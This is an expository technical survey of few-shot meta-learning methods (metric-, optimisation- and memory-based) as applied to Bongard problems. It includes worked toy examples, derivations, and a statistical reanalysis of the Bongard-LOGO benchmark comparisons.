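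$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\frac{4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2}{8\left(1+\frac1K\right)^2\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c^2)+16\left(1+\frac1K\right)\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma)+\mathbb{E}\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert^4}$$

Here μ_a and μ_b are the true class means, Σ is the covariance of the means across classes, Σ_c is the covariance within a class, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (The published theorem leaves Σ out of the middle term, but their own second lemma puts it there.)

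K appears only in the factor 1 + 1/K, which is 2 for one example, 1.17 for six, and approaches 1 as K grows. Six examples a side therefore achieve five-sixths of the possible reduction in this factor. The limit of 1 reflects variation in the query itself, which more support examples cannot reduce. The bound is loose, however. With no variation within classes, accuracy would be perfect, but the bound stays below 100% if some pairs of classes are further apart than others.

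The bound assumes that each image has one fixed label, which is a more serious problem for abstract concepts. If the learner also has to work out which attribute defines the class, extra examples help by ruling out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues gave a logistic regression the true attributes of each face, so it did not have to recognise them from the image. It scored 91.1% with five examples a side and 98.2% with twenty. Much of the error with few examples was therefore due to ambiguity about which attribute defined the class, which the bound leaves out.

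The number of examples per class in meta-training also affects accuracy. On miniImageNet, Cao and colleagues' ProtoNet scored 48.9% on one-shot tasks after one-shot training, but 40.0% after ten-shot training. Training with more examples led the backbone to spread its embeddings over more dimensions and to pack each class less tightly relative to the distances between classes. This creates a trade-off for Bongard problems, because representing the many possible concepts takes many dimensions, but most of those dimensions are irrelevant to any one puzzle and add noise to the distances.

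### Relation Networks

*Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed distance with a trained comparison. Its Relation Network adds up the embeddings of each class's support examples, joins the sum to the query's embedding, and passes the pair through a small neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Sung and colleagues argue that a fixed distance only compares features one by one, whereas a trained comparison can combine them in non-linear ways.

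On miniImageNet, this flexibility made little difference. The Relation Network scored 50.4% with one example per class and 65.3% with five, against 49.4% and 68.2% for the ProtoNet. (The ProtoNet had trained on episodes with more classes, which seems to help it.)

The design also has two weaknesses for Bongard problems. First, the trained comparison receives only the sum of a class's embeddings. In the toy episode, the positives' sizes add up to 12 whether they are 0, 4 and 8 or 4, 4 and 4, so the sum does not show whether size varies unless the backbone encodes size in a richer way. Second, the network scores each class without using the other class's examples, even though the negatives in a Bongard problem help define the concept.

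### Meta-Baseline

*Meta-Baseline* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the finding that an ordinary classifier, trained on all the training classes at once, often produces embeddings as good as those from meta-learning. It combines the two approaches in two stages.

First, they train a backbone and an output layer to sort images into all the *base classes*, the classes available for training, and then throw the output layer away. Second, they meta-train the backbone on episodes drawn from the same classes, using the cosine similarity between the query and each prototype:

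$$P_\theta(y=k\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp\big(\tau\cos(f_\theta(x),c_k)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\tau\cos(f_\theta(x),c_j)\big)}$$

The scale τ is a trained number that starts at 10. Without it, no probability in a two-class episode could exceed 88%.

Meta-Baseline is metric-based because it classifies each query by its similarity to the class averages, without fitting any weights to the support set. Pre-training only changes the starting weights for meta-training.

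On miniImageNet with one example per class, the pre-trained classifier scored 58.9% with this head before meta-training and 63.2% after. Chen and colleagues' own ProtoNet, with the same type of backbone but no pre-training, scored 53.8%.

Chen and colleagues also found that cosine similarity beat squared distance after pre-training, by 63.3% to 60.2%, whereas Snell and colleagues had found the opposite when training from scratch. Chen and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity already suits the pre-trained embeddings, so meta-training has to change them less. Another possible reason is that cosine similarity ignores the length of the query's embedding. *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier* (2021) derives a bound for prototype classifiers that depends on how much embedding lengths vary.

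On the toy episode, the cosine head with τ = 10 classifies both queries correctly (99.6% positive and 81% negative), but this result depends on where zero falls on the size scale. Subtracting 3, the average size of the six support examples, from every size makes the head misclassify the first query, as the ProtoNet did. This shift does not change squared distances.

As meta-training went on, accuracy on new images of the base classes kept rising, while accuracy on new classes could fall. Meta-training also helped more when the new classes resembled the base classes. In a reduced version of a larger photograph collection, it added 4.2 percentage points to accuracy with one example per class when Chen and colleagues split the classes at random, but only 1.5 when the training and test classes came from different broad categories. Meta-training may therefore help less on Bongard problems, where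 a test concept can have little in common with the training concepts.

For ordinary photographs, the choice of backbone can matter more than any of these refinements. In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) put a cosine prototype head on a small transformer pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. It reached 97.0% on miniImageNet without any meta-training. But miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the backbone had probably already trained on images of the test classes.

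Generated Bongard problems have no base classes for Meta-Baseline's first stage, so Nie and colleagues either skipped that stage and meta-trained from scratch or replaced it with contrastive pre-training.

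## Optimisation-based learners: the algorithm and what it favours

An optimisation-based learner refits some of its weights to each episode's support set, so, unlike a ProtoNet, it can correct for support examples that fall on the wrong side of its boundary. How much it corrects depends on which weights it fits and how long it runs.

### MAML

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML). MAML works with any network that gradient descent can train. Meta-training learns only the weights θ from which the network starts each episode.

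Write L_S for the loss on the support set and L_Q for the loss on the queries. In each episode, MAML copies θ and takes a gradient step of size α on the support set (the inner step). It then measures the query loss at the new weights θ′ and uses that loss to move θ itself (the outer step, of size β):

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_S(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta')$$

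In practice MAML often takes several inner steps, and each outer step sums the query losses over a batch of episodes. The starting weights only have to lead to a good classifier after a few steps on the support set, so they don't have to classify well before those steps.

Since θ′ depends on θ, the outer gradient has to pass through the inner step. For a single inner step the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta')=\big(I-\alpha H_S(\theta)\big)\,\nabla L_Q(\theta')$$

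where I is the identity matrix and H_S is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. H_S describes how the inner gradient would change if θ moved slightly. If the support loss has curvature 10 in some direction and α is 0.01, the outer gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in that direction. Directions with other curvatures shrink by other amounts, so the second-order term changes the direction of the update as well as its length.

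First-order MAML leaves out H_S. Finn and colleagues found that this barely changed accuracy on miniImageNet. With one example per class, first-order MAML scored 48.1% and full MAML 48.7%, and with five examples both scored about 63.1%. Leaving out H_S also made the computation about a third faster. They suggest that networks of this type are nearly linear over short distances, in which case the second derivatives are close to zero.

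A simple regression experiment shows what good starting weights can encode. Each task was a sine curve with its own height and phase, which the network had to reconstruct from a few points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, Finn and colleagues' network drew the other half roughly correctly, so its starting weights had captured that the curves are periodic. A network pretrained on all the curves at once and then fine-tuned on the same points failed. Finn and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training data, because the same input had different correct outputs on different curves. Bongard problems contain the same sort of contradiction, since a drawing's label depends on the puzzle.

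### Adapting only the head

MAML's inner steps change every layer of the network. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this is necessary by training networks with ordinary MAML on miniImageNet and then freezing some of the layers at test time. The networks had four convolutional layers and a final linear layer, the head.

| Layers frozen at test time | 1 example per class | 5 examples per class |
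|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after the inner steps, using canonical correlation analysis, which scores similarity from 0 to 1. The convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. This was already true after 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations. They conclude that MAML works mainly by reusing features its starting weights already compute, and hardly at all by learning new ones in the episode.

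ANIL ("almost no inner loop") simplifies MAML by applying the inner steps only to the head, in both training and testing. The outer loop still trains the whole network. ANIL scored 46.7% and 61.5% on miniImageNet. On 20-way tasks with handwritten characters and one example per class, it scored 96.2%, compared with 93.7% for MAML. It ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time.

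I would put the conclusion a little less strongly than Raghu and colleagues do, at least for episodes the size of a Bongard problem, which has six examples per side. Freezing the backbone lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points with one example per class, but by 2.1 points with five, which is more than the reported error margins. They also note that they mainly tested standard benchmarks, where an image belongs to the same class in every episode, so an embedding that suits one episode will usually suit the next.

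They then removed the head at test time and classified queries by their cosine similarity to the support examples, as in Matching Networks. Accuracy after ANIL training was 48.0% and 62.2%, slightly better than with the head. The backbone trained by an optimisation-based method therefore worked just as well with a metric-based rule.

Kao, Chiu and Chen (2021) offer an explanation in *MAML is a Noisy Contrastive Learner in Classification*. If the backbone stays fixed during the episode and the head takes one gradient step from zero, the scores for a query depend on inner products between its embedding and the support embeddings, as in the linear attention read. The outer loss trains the backbone to raise those inner products within a class and lower them between classes. This is a supervised contrastive objective, similar to what a metric-based learner does. A non-zero starting head adds noise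 to this objective, and Kao and colleagues found that resetting the head to zero after every outer step improved accuracy.

This objective is consistent across episodes for object classes but not for Bongard problems, where the backbone therefore has the same difficulty as a ProtoNet's.

### MetaOptNet

MetaOptNet takes the fitting of the head to its logical end. Lee, Maji and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization*, use a *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. For two classes with labels y_i = ±1 and embeddings z_i, the usual form is

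$$\min_{w,b}\;\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \max\big(0,\;1-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)\big)$$

Minimising the first term widens the gap, whose width is 2/‖w‖. The second term penalises examples that lie inside the gap or on the wrong side of it, and C sets how heavily. Lee and colleagues use a multi-class version without the offset b. The problem is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

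Meta-training has to know how the solution would change if the backbone moved an embedding slightly. MAML gets this by working back through its inner steps. MetaOptNet uses the optimality conditions instead, a set of equations that hold at the solution and that mathematicians call the KKT conditions. Collect them as g(v, z) = 0, where z stands for the embeddings and v for the solution (the weights together with the multipliers that enforce the constraints). If z moves, v has to move in such a way that the equations still hold, and the implicit function theorem gives the rate:

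$$\frac{dv}{dz}=-\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial v}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}$$

This is a system of linear equations. It needs no record of the steps the solver took, and the answer does not depend on where the solver started.

The optimal w is always a weighted sum of the support embeddings, so the solver can look for the weights in that sum instead of solving for w directly, which would be slow with 16,000 features per image. There is one weight per example and class, which makes 24 unknowns for a Bongard problem. In practice, Lee and colleagues stop the solver after three iterations, which they found slightly more accurate than running it to the end, so the w it returns is only approximately optimal.

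They compared the SVM with a prototype head on the same backbones. CIFAR-FS and FC100 in the table below both split the same 100 object classes. CIFAR-FS splits them at random, while FC100 keeps related classes on the same side of the split.

| Benchmark and backbone | Prototype head, 1 / 5 examples | SVM head, 1 / 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet, 4 layers | 53.5% / 70.7% | 52.9% / 68.8% |
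| miniImageNet, 12 layers | 59.3% / 75.6% | 62.6% / 78.6% |
| CIFAR-FS, 12 layers | 72.2% / 83.5% | 72.0% / 84.2% |
| FC100, 12 layers | 37.5% / 52.5% | 41.1% / 55.5% |

On miniImageNet, the SVM helped only with the larger backbone, which produces ten times as many features. This fits the concern that prototypes give irrelevant features the same weight as relevant ones. The SVM also helped more when the test classes were unlike the training classes, which is promising for Bongard problems with new concepts.

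In this comparison, though, Lee and colleagues gave the SVM up to 15 examples per class in meta-training, even for one-shot tests, while the prototype head trained with the same number as in the test. With one example in each of two classes, the SVM's widest-gap boundary is the same as the ProtoNet's, halfway between the two points. The match is looser in the five-class tasks used here, but the SVM's one-shot gains may still come largely from the backbone that its training produced and less from the boundary it draws at test time. Regularisation mattered even more, since without it the SVM with the larger backbone scored only 51.1% on one-shot miniImageNet.

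### The toy episode, twice

The toy episode shows how much two optimisation-based heads can differ. Its positives are at (1, 0), (1, 4) and (1, 8) and its negatives at (-1, 0), (-1, 4) and (-1, 2). Only the first coordinate, convexity, is relevant.

Take first an ANIL-style head, a logistic classifier that starts at zero and makes one gradient step of size a on the average support loss. At the start it gives every example a probability of one half, so every example pulls on the weights with the same strength:

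$$w=\frac{a}{2n}\sum_i y_i z_i=\frac{a}{12}\,(6,6)=a\,(0.5,\,0.5)$$

The offset stays at zero because the three positives and three negatives cancel. When each class has the same number of examples, the sum is always proportional to the difference between the two prototypes, which here is (2, 2). One step therefore gives convexity and size equal weight, as a ProtoNet does. The two methods differ only in the position of the boundary. The ProtoNet puts it halfway between the prototypes and classifies both queries as negative, while the gradient step puts it through the origin and classifies both as positive.

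The second head is an SVM with a C large enough to rule out errors on the support set. The example (1, 0) requires w₁ + b ≥ 1, where w₁ is the weight on convexity, and the example (-1, 0) requires w₁ - b ≥ 1. Adding the two gives w₁ ≥ 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies this inequality is (1, 0), with b = 0, and it also satisfies the other four constraints.

| | One gradient step | Maximum margin |
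|---|---|---|
| Weights | a(0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Score for (1, 1), truly positive | a (right) | 1 (right) |
| Score for (-1, 3), truly negative | a (wrong) | -1 (right) |
| Support examples misclassified | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Both heads are linear and optimisation-based, and they use the same six points, but one has the bias of a prototype classifier while the other is unaffected by size.

More gradient steps bring the first head closer to the second. With a = 0.1, the second query is still wrong after five steps. After eight, both queries are right and the weight on size has fallen to about a third of the weight on convexity, though the head still misclassifies the support example (-1, 4). Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this tendency is general. If a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent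 on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, even without a penalty term. Their theorem treats an offset as one more weight to keep small, which can change the limiting direction but does not in this episode. The remaining gap in direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from 100 to 10,000. An inner loop of five or ten steps therefore stops far from the limit.

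If C is very small, the SVM's direction is again the difference between the prototypes, because errors on the support set are penalised only lightly and every example has equal influence. In the toy episode this happens at any C up to 1/30.

The SVM also has an advantage in two dimensions that it would partly lose in a real embedding. It recovers the right weights because the sizes of the positives and negatives overlap, so size alone cannot separate them. If the positives had sizes 5, 6 and 8 and the negatives 0, 2 and 4, the widest gap would lie between (1, 5) and (-1, 4), and the SVM would give size half the weight of convexity. With six examples a side, a single irrelevant feature separates the classes this cleanly by chance in only 2 of the 924 possible arrangements, or 0.2%. With eleven or more features, however, a linear boundary can separate twelve points in any way, barring special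 coincidences. A perfect fit to the support set is then no evidence that the weights are right, and the SVM chooses among the boundaries that fit by its preference for a wide gap. If the embeddings happened to be equally long and all at right angles to one another, that preference would give weights proportional to the prototype difference.

### What a gradient step can represent

A memory-based learner can in principle compute any function of the support set and the query, given a large enough network. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that MAML can approximate any such function that does not depend on the order of the examples, even though its learning rule is plain gradient descent. It can do this in a single gradient step, given a deep enough network with suitable starting weights. In Bongard problems, the order of the examples does not matter.

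The proof is by construction. For one support example, a gradient step can change a weight matrix only in a very restricted way, by adding the product of two vectors (a rank-one matrix). Finn and Levine get around this by stacking N linear layers, each of which contributes one such change. After the step, with K support examples x_k and labels y_k, the network's output for a query x is

$$h\left(-\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_i\,e(y_k)\,\kappa_i(x_k,x)\right)$$

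Each κ_i compares a support example with the query, e(y_k) encodes the label, the matrices A_i keep the contributions of different layers separate, and h is another network. The κ_i can detect particular combinations of example and query. The sum then records the contents of the support set and the query, and h can map that record to any answer.

The theorem also requires the network to have extra adaptable inputs, which break a symmetry in the comparisons. The label must also be recoverable from the gradient of the inner loss. This holds for cross-entropy and squared error but, according to Finn and Levine, not for absolute error or the hinge loss (the penalty used in SVMs). The theorem does not cover ANIL, because the construction relies on changing layers below the head.

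The result is a weak guide to practice, because the construction is essentially a lookup table and nothing guarantees that meta-training will find it. But it does mean that if full MAML does worse than a memory-based learner on abstract concepts, the reason need not be that gradient descent cannot express the required rule. Depth did matter in one of Finn and Levine's experiments, where networks had to infer a cubic polynomial from 40 points in one gradient step. With the number of weights held at about 40,000, MAML improved as they added layers, whereas a network that was told the coefficients gained nothing beyond one hidden layer.

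MAML was also tested against two memory-based learners, one of them SNAIL, on tasks outside the training range: sine curves with larger amplitudes and different phases, and handwritten characters that had been stretched or slanted. All three methods did about equally well on familiar tasks, but MAML held up better as tasks moved further from the training range. Gradient descent usually remains sensible on a new support set, while a learned rule can break down. A slanted character is much less novel than a new abstract concept, so I'd treat this result as only suggestive for Bongard problems.

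### The starting point as a prior

A few steps of gradient descent from θ produce weights that are still close to θ. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) interprets θ as the centre of a prior, a distribution over the weights that a new task is likely to need. The inner steps then balance fitting the support set against staying near that centre. This is exact for linear regression with squared error, but only an interpretation for deep networks. In the linear case, the weights after k steps are the most probable ones given the support set and a Gaussian prior centred on θ. The prior's width depends on k, the step size and the support examples.

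The linear case shows which weights the prior holds back. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the inner steps cover a fraction

$$1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$$

of the distance from θ to the best fit. In regression, curvature is high for features with large values and low for features with small ones. Suppose a linear model without an offset fits the toy labels by minimising half the mean squared error, with a step size of 0.05. Five steps cover nearly the whole distance in the direction that is mostly size, and only 21% in the direction that is mostly convexity. The final weight on convexity would therefore depend mainly on θ.

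That is a problem if the same θ has to serve every puzzle. Meta-training can make θ suit the average concept, but it cannot determine in advance whether convexity or size will matter. A good prior for Bongard problems would assume that a few features matter and the rest don't, without specifying which. A Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear head cannot express this, because it favours many moderate weights over a few large ones. Grant and colleagues point out that meta-training could also learn a matrix that rescales the inner gradients, and so adjust the prior's width as well as its centre. This would help with features that are always unhelpful or always on the wrong scale, but the prior would still be Gaussian.

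MAML's learned starting weights, as well as its small number of inner steps, help keep it from overfitting. Finn and Levine trained a model on handwritten characters with five inner steps, then ran 100 at test time, and its accuracy did not drop. A network with random starting weights fitted the 20 support examples perfectly but failed on the queries.

### When adapting the backbone helps

Fitting the head cannot recover a concept that the embedding has lost. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (2021) shows through statistical analysis that a frozen representation can leave an error that no amount of data from the new task removes, and that adapting the representation needs fewer examples in some cases.

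Some experiments point the same way. *BOIL* (2020) reverses ANIL by freezing the head during the inner steps and adapting only the layers below it, which forces the features to change. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when test images come from a different domain than training images, and suggests that MAML's reliance on feature reuse may be a weakness there. Outside image classification, *Meta-Learning for Physically-Constrained Neural System Identification* (2025) trained networks to model physical systems and got its best results from full and first-order MAML, ahead of ten variants that adapted only some layers. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) used MAML to teach small convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes are the same.

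Recent work on large pretrained networks has also weakened the worry that adapting millions of weights to a few examples must cause overfitting. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that fine-tuning all the weights consistently beat methods that adapt only a few parameters, even with extremely few examples. Fine-tuning barely changed the weights, and changed them most in the last few blocks of the network. The pretrained weights seem to act as a prior, since a good starting point leaves little to change. In medical imaging, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) got its worst result from training only the head.

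The order of fitting can matter as well. *FACT* (2026) describes a common recipe that first fits the head on a frozen backbone and then fine-tunes everything, and notes that on many datasets this beats either step alone. One plausible reason is that the gradient reaches the backbone through the head's weights. A random head therefore sends the backbone in an arbitrary direction, and a head at zero sends it no gradient at all. (It follows that MAML with a zero head and a single inner step adapts exactly what ANIL adapts.)

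None of these studies used Bongard problems. Most changed the kind of image, whereas a new Bongard concept keeps the same kind of drawing and changes which features matter. Twelve drawings are probably too few to add a feature the backbone lacks, but they might be enough to strengthen one it represents weakly. Test-time training applies the same idea to the grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark by adapting a large model's weights to each new puzzle.

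## The head-to-head comparison on Bongard-LOGO drawings

The toy episode shows how each head uses a fixed embedding, but not how the families compare once the backbone has adapted to thousands of puzzles. Nie and colleagues tested this when they introduced Bongard-LOGO, training methods from all three families on the same puzzles with the same backbone. They concluded that each family does best on different tasks. Their scores are useful but give that conclusion little support, least of all for abstract concepts.

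### Drawing puzzles with programs

LOGO is a programming language in which a "turtle" draws by following commands. In Bongard-LOGO, each command draws one stroke, either a line or an arc, with a given length, angle and style. The style can be plain, zigzag, or a chain of small circles, squares or triangles. Each shape's size, position and orientation are random, and the concept never depends on them.

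The 12,000 puzzles are of three types. In the 3,600 *free-form* puzzles, the concept is a random sequence of strokes, which usually has no name. Some negatives differ from the positives by a single stroke, such as a zigzag in place of a straight line. In the 4,000 *basic shape* puzzles, the concept is one shape category or a pair, such as a fan and a trapezoid, drawn from 627 human-designed shapes. The 4,400 *abstract shape* puzzles use the same shapes, but the concept is one of 25 attributes, such as "convex" or "symmetric", or a pair of them. Each free-form or basic concept appears in one puzzle, while each abstract concept appears in 20.

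These types require a backbone to treat stroke style in conflicting ways. Stroke style can decide the answer in a free-form puzzle, but it is a distraction in the other two, where a trapezoid made of little circles still counts as a trapezoid.

### What the test puzzles require

Nie and colleagues used 9,300 puzzles for training and 900 for validation. The remaining 1,800 form four test splits, each of which requires a different kind of generalisation:

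- **Longer free-form shapes (600 puzzles).** The shapes have one more stroke than the longest in training.
- **New shape pairs (480 puzzles).** The concept is a combination of two basic shapes. According to Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, training includes both shapes but never together.
- **New attribute pairs (400 puzzles).** There are 20 pairs of abstract attributes, with 20 puzzles each. Every attribute appears in training, but these pairs do not.
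- **Held-out attribute (320 puzzles).** The attribute is "has eight straight lines", including its combinations with other attributes. It never appears in training.

Nie and colleagues chose eight straight lines because training includes other numbers of lines, so they expected generalising to eight to be easy. The split therefore tests whether a learner can extend a familiar kind of concept to a new number. It is much weaker evidence of whether the learner could pick up an entirely new kind of concept, such as symmetry.

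### Eight methods on one backbone

The comparison includes one memory-based method (SNAIL), two optimisation-based methods (MetaOptNet and ANIL) and three metric-based methods (ProtoNet and two versions of Meta-Baseline). One version of Meta-Baseline is meta-trained from scratch, and the other starts from contrastive pre-training with MoCo.

Nie and colleagues added two baselines that they describe as not meta-learning. *WReN-Bongard* adapts a network built for Raven's matrices, the IQ-test grids with a missing panel. It embeds each image, then applies a small *relation network* to pairs of support examples and to each support example paired with the query. A final network combines the results from the positive and negative sides into a probability that the query is positive.

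The cruder *CNN-Baseline* stacks the query with the six positives as if they were seven colour channels of one image, does the same with the six negatives, and passes both stacks through a convolutional network. This seems a poor fit for the puzzles, because the first layer compares images point by point, but matching shapes can appear anywhere in the drawing and at any angle.

The label "not meta-learning" is debatable. Both baselines train on the query labels of thousands of puzzles and meet the usual definition of a memory-based learner, though their architectures differ from SNAIL's.

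All eight methods use a ResNet-15, a 15-layer convolutional network that outputs 128 features. Nie and colleagues trained each method for 100 passes through the training puzzles, with the same optimiser and learning rate, and kept the other settings from each method's original work. They ran each experiment three times.

### The scores

The table gives accuracy in percent (chance is 50%). The test average weights the four splits equally, and the last column gives the largest ± figure that Nie and colleagues report for any test split.

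| Method | Training | Longer free-form shapes | New shape pairs | New attribute pairs | Held-out attribute | Test average | Largest ± in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAIL | 59.2 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 3.6 |
| ProtoNet | 73.3 | 64.6 | 72.4 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 1.3 |
| MetaOptNet | 75.9 | 60.3 | 71.7 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 2.5 |
| ANIL | 69.7 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 2.0 |
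| Meta-Baseline, from scratch | 75.4 | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 66.8 | 1.3 |
| Meta-Baseline, MoCo | 81.2 | 65.9 | 72.2 | 63.9 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 1.4 |
| WReN-Bongard | 78.7 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 52.3 | 1.0 |
| CNN-Baseline | 61.4 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 2.9 |
| People, "expert" | – | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 | (same score) | 93.2 | 7.0 |
| People, "amateur" | – | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | (same score) | 80.0 | 11.7 |

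The three prototype-based methods lead, with MetaOptNet about two points behind. SNAIL and ANIL are well below them, and the two extra baselines are close to chance. No method comes near the careful human participants. (A further version of Meta-Baseline, pre-trained to reconstruct the drawing programs, averaged 70.7%, and later methods have scored higher still.)

The human scores come from twelve people, who each attempted 20 randomly chosen puzzles per test set. Nie and colleagues reported one human score for the two abstract splits combined, so the averages above count it twice. Participants first received an explanation of each puzzle type and instructions for solving it, which normally took 30 to 60 minutes to absorb.

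Nie and colleagues divided the participants into six "experts" and six "amateurs" according to how long they spent on the instructions and the puzzles, not their prior skill. They describe the amateurs as people who skimmed or ignored the instructions. The groups differed most on abstract shapes, where the amateurs scored almost 20 points lower.

Careful people outscored the models by far too much for chance to explain. The amateurs' lead on abstract shapes is less secure. Nie and colleagues report that amateurs averaged 71.0% ± 9.6 on these puzzles. If 9.6 is the standard deviation across six people, the standard error of that average is about 3.9 points. The highest model average here is 64.3%, less than two standard errors below the amateurs' average.

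### Does each family have preferred tasks?

Nie and colleagues write that SNAIL seems to sacrifice accuracy on free-form and basic shapes to do well on abstract ones. They also find that the metric-based ProtoNet performs much like the two Meta-Baselines, and that optimisation-based methods tend to lose more accuracy between training and test.

SNAIL doesn't do particularly well on abstract shapes, though. It trails ProtoNet on every split, by 8.3 and 12.2 points on free-form and basic shapes and by 2.3 and 4.1 points on the abstract ones. The gap narrows on abstract puzzles mainly because ProtoNet's advantage on basic shapes disappears. ANIL belongs to a different family but scores within 1.2 points of SNAIL on every split. Scores this flat across the splits look more like a sign of weak learning in general than a trait of memory-based methods.

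Training accuracy supports this reading. SNAIL scored 59.2% on its own training puzzles and 59.5% on the test puzzles. It underfitted, although one might expect a flexible learner to memorise so few puzzles. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of how a well-trained memory-based learner would generalise.

It is unclear why SNAIL learned so little. The shared optimiser settings may have suited it badly, or a general rule for using the examples may be hard to find when the puzzles are so mixed. Poor visual features may not fully explain the result. In *Bongard-RWR+* (2025), which represents Bongard concepts in real-world images, SNAIL received embeddings from a large pretrained network and still scored near chance. But the other supervised methods in that test, including WReN, also scored near chance, so the puzzles may have been too hard for all of them.

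The claim about optimisation-based methods is partly right. From training to test, accuracy falls by about 12 points for MetaOptNet and 11 for ANIL, compared with 7 for ProtoNet. But accuracy falls by 14.5 points for Meta-Baseline with MoCo, which is also metric-based, more than for any other meta-learner in the table. Contrastive pre-training raised its training accuracy by almost six points but left its test average unchanged.

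The fall in accuracy from training to test is, on its own, a poor measure of which family generalises best, because its size mostly reflects how well a method fits its training puzzles. SNAIL has no fall because it never learned the training puzzles. MetaOptNet falls by 12 points but still beats SNAIL on every test split.

Differences within a family can be larger than differences between families. MetaOptNet averages 5.2 points more than ANIL, which is also optimisation-based, but only 1.9 points less than ProtoNet, which is metric-based. Most of its lead over ANIL comes from new shape pairs, where it leads by almost 13 points. Both methods fit a linear head to the support set, but MetaOptNet finds a close approximation to the boundary with the widest gap between classes, while ANIL takes gradient steps from a learned starting point.

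MetaOptNet's similarity to ProtoNet is not surprising, since an SVM with 128 features can fit twelve examples perfectly while learning little about which features matter. ANIL's result is more puzzling, because its head would point in the same direction as ProtoNet's after a single step from zero, yet it scores seven points lower. Its training accuracy is also lower, so part of the gap may be due to its backbone not learning as well.

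### How much of this is noise?

The ± figures reflect variation between training runs, but not the variation that would come from using a different set of test puzzles. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (Lafargue, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula for this second source of error as the standard deviation of accuracy across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

Nie and colleagues report only averages, but a rough estimate is possible because every answer is simply right or wrong. If a method answers each query correctly with probability p, and the answers are independent, its score on n queries has a standard error of

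$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Each puzzle has two queries, so the 320 puzzles with the held-out attribute give 640 answers. An accuracy of 65% then has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 640), or 1.9 percentage points. If two methods' mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error √2 times as large.

| Test split | Queries | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a difference | Gap between the top two | ProtoNet minus MetaOptNet | ProtoNet minus SNAIL |
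|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer free-form shapes | 1,200 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| New shape pairs | 960 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.2 |
| New attribute pairs | 800 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Held-out attribute | 640 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

By this estimate, no split has a clear winner. The order of ProtoNet and the two Meta-Baselines could easily change with new puzzles. ProtoNet leads MetaOptNet by more than two standard errors only on free-form shapes. On both abstract-shape splits, even SNAIL trails by less than two standard errors. The six meta-learners' scores span only about four points on each abstract split, compared with 14 on new shape pairs.

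The true error of a difference may be smaller, because all the methods faced the same puzzles and probably found many of the same ones hard. Lafargue and colleagues recommend *paired tests*, which compare two methods task by task and so cancel out the difficulty they share. If A and B are the accuracies of the two methods on a task, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

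In one of Lafargue and colleagues' examples, with photographs of traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. A correlation that strong would reduce the error of a difference on the held-out attribute from 2.7 points to 1.5, but ProtoNet's 2.1-point lead over MetaOptNet would still be inconclusive. The correlation is probably weaker in Bongard-LOGO, because a score based on two queries is much noisier than one based on the 75 queries per task that they typically used. Averaging over three runs also reduces the error a little, but cannot remove it because the runs share the same test puzzles.

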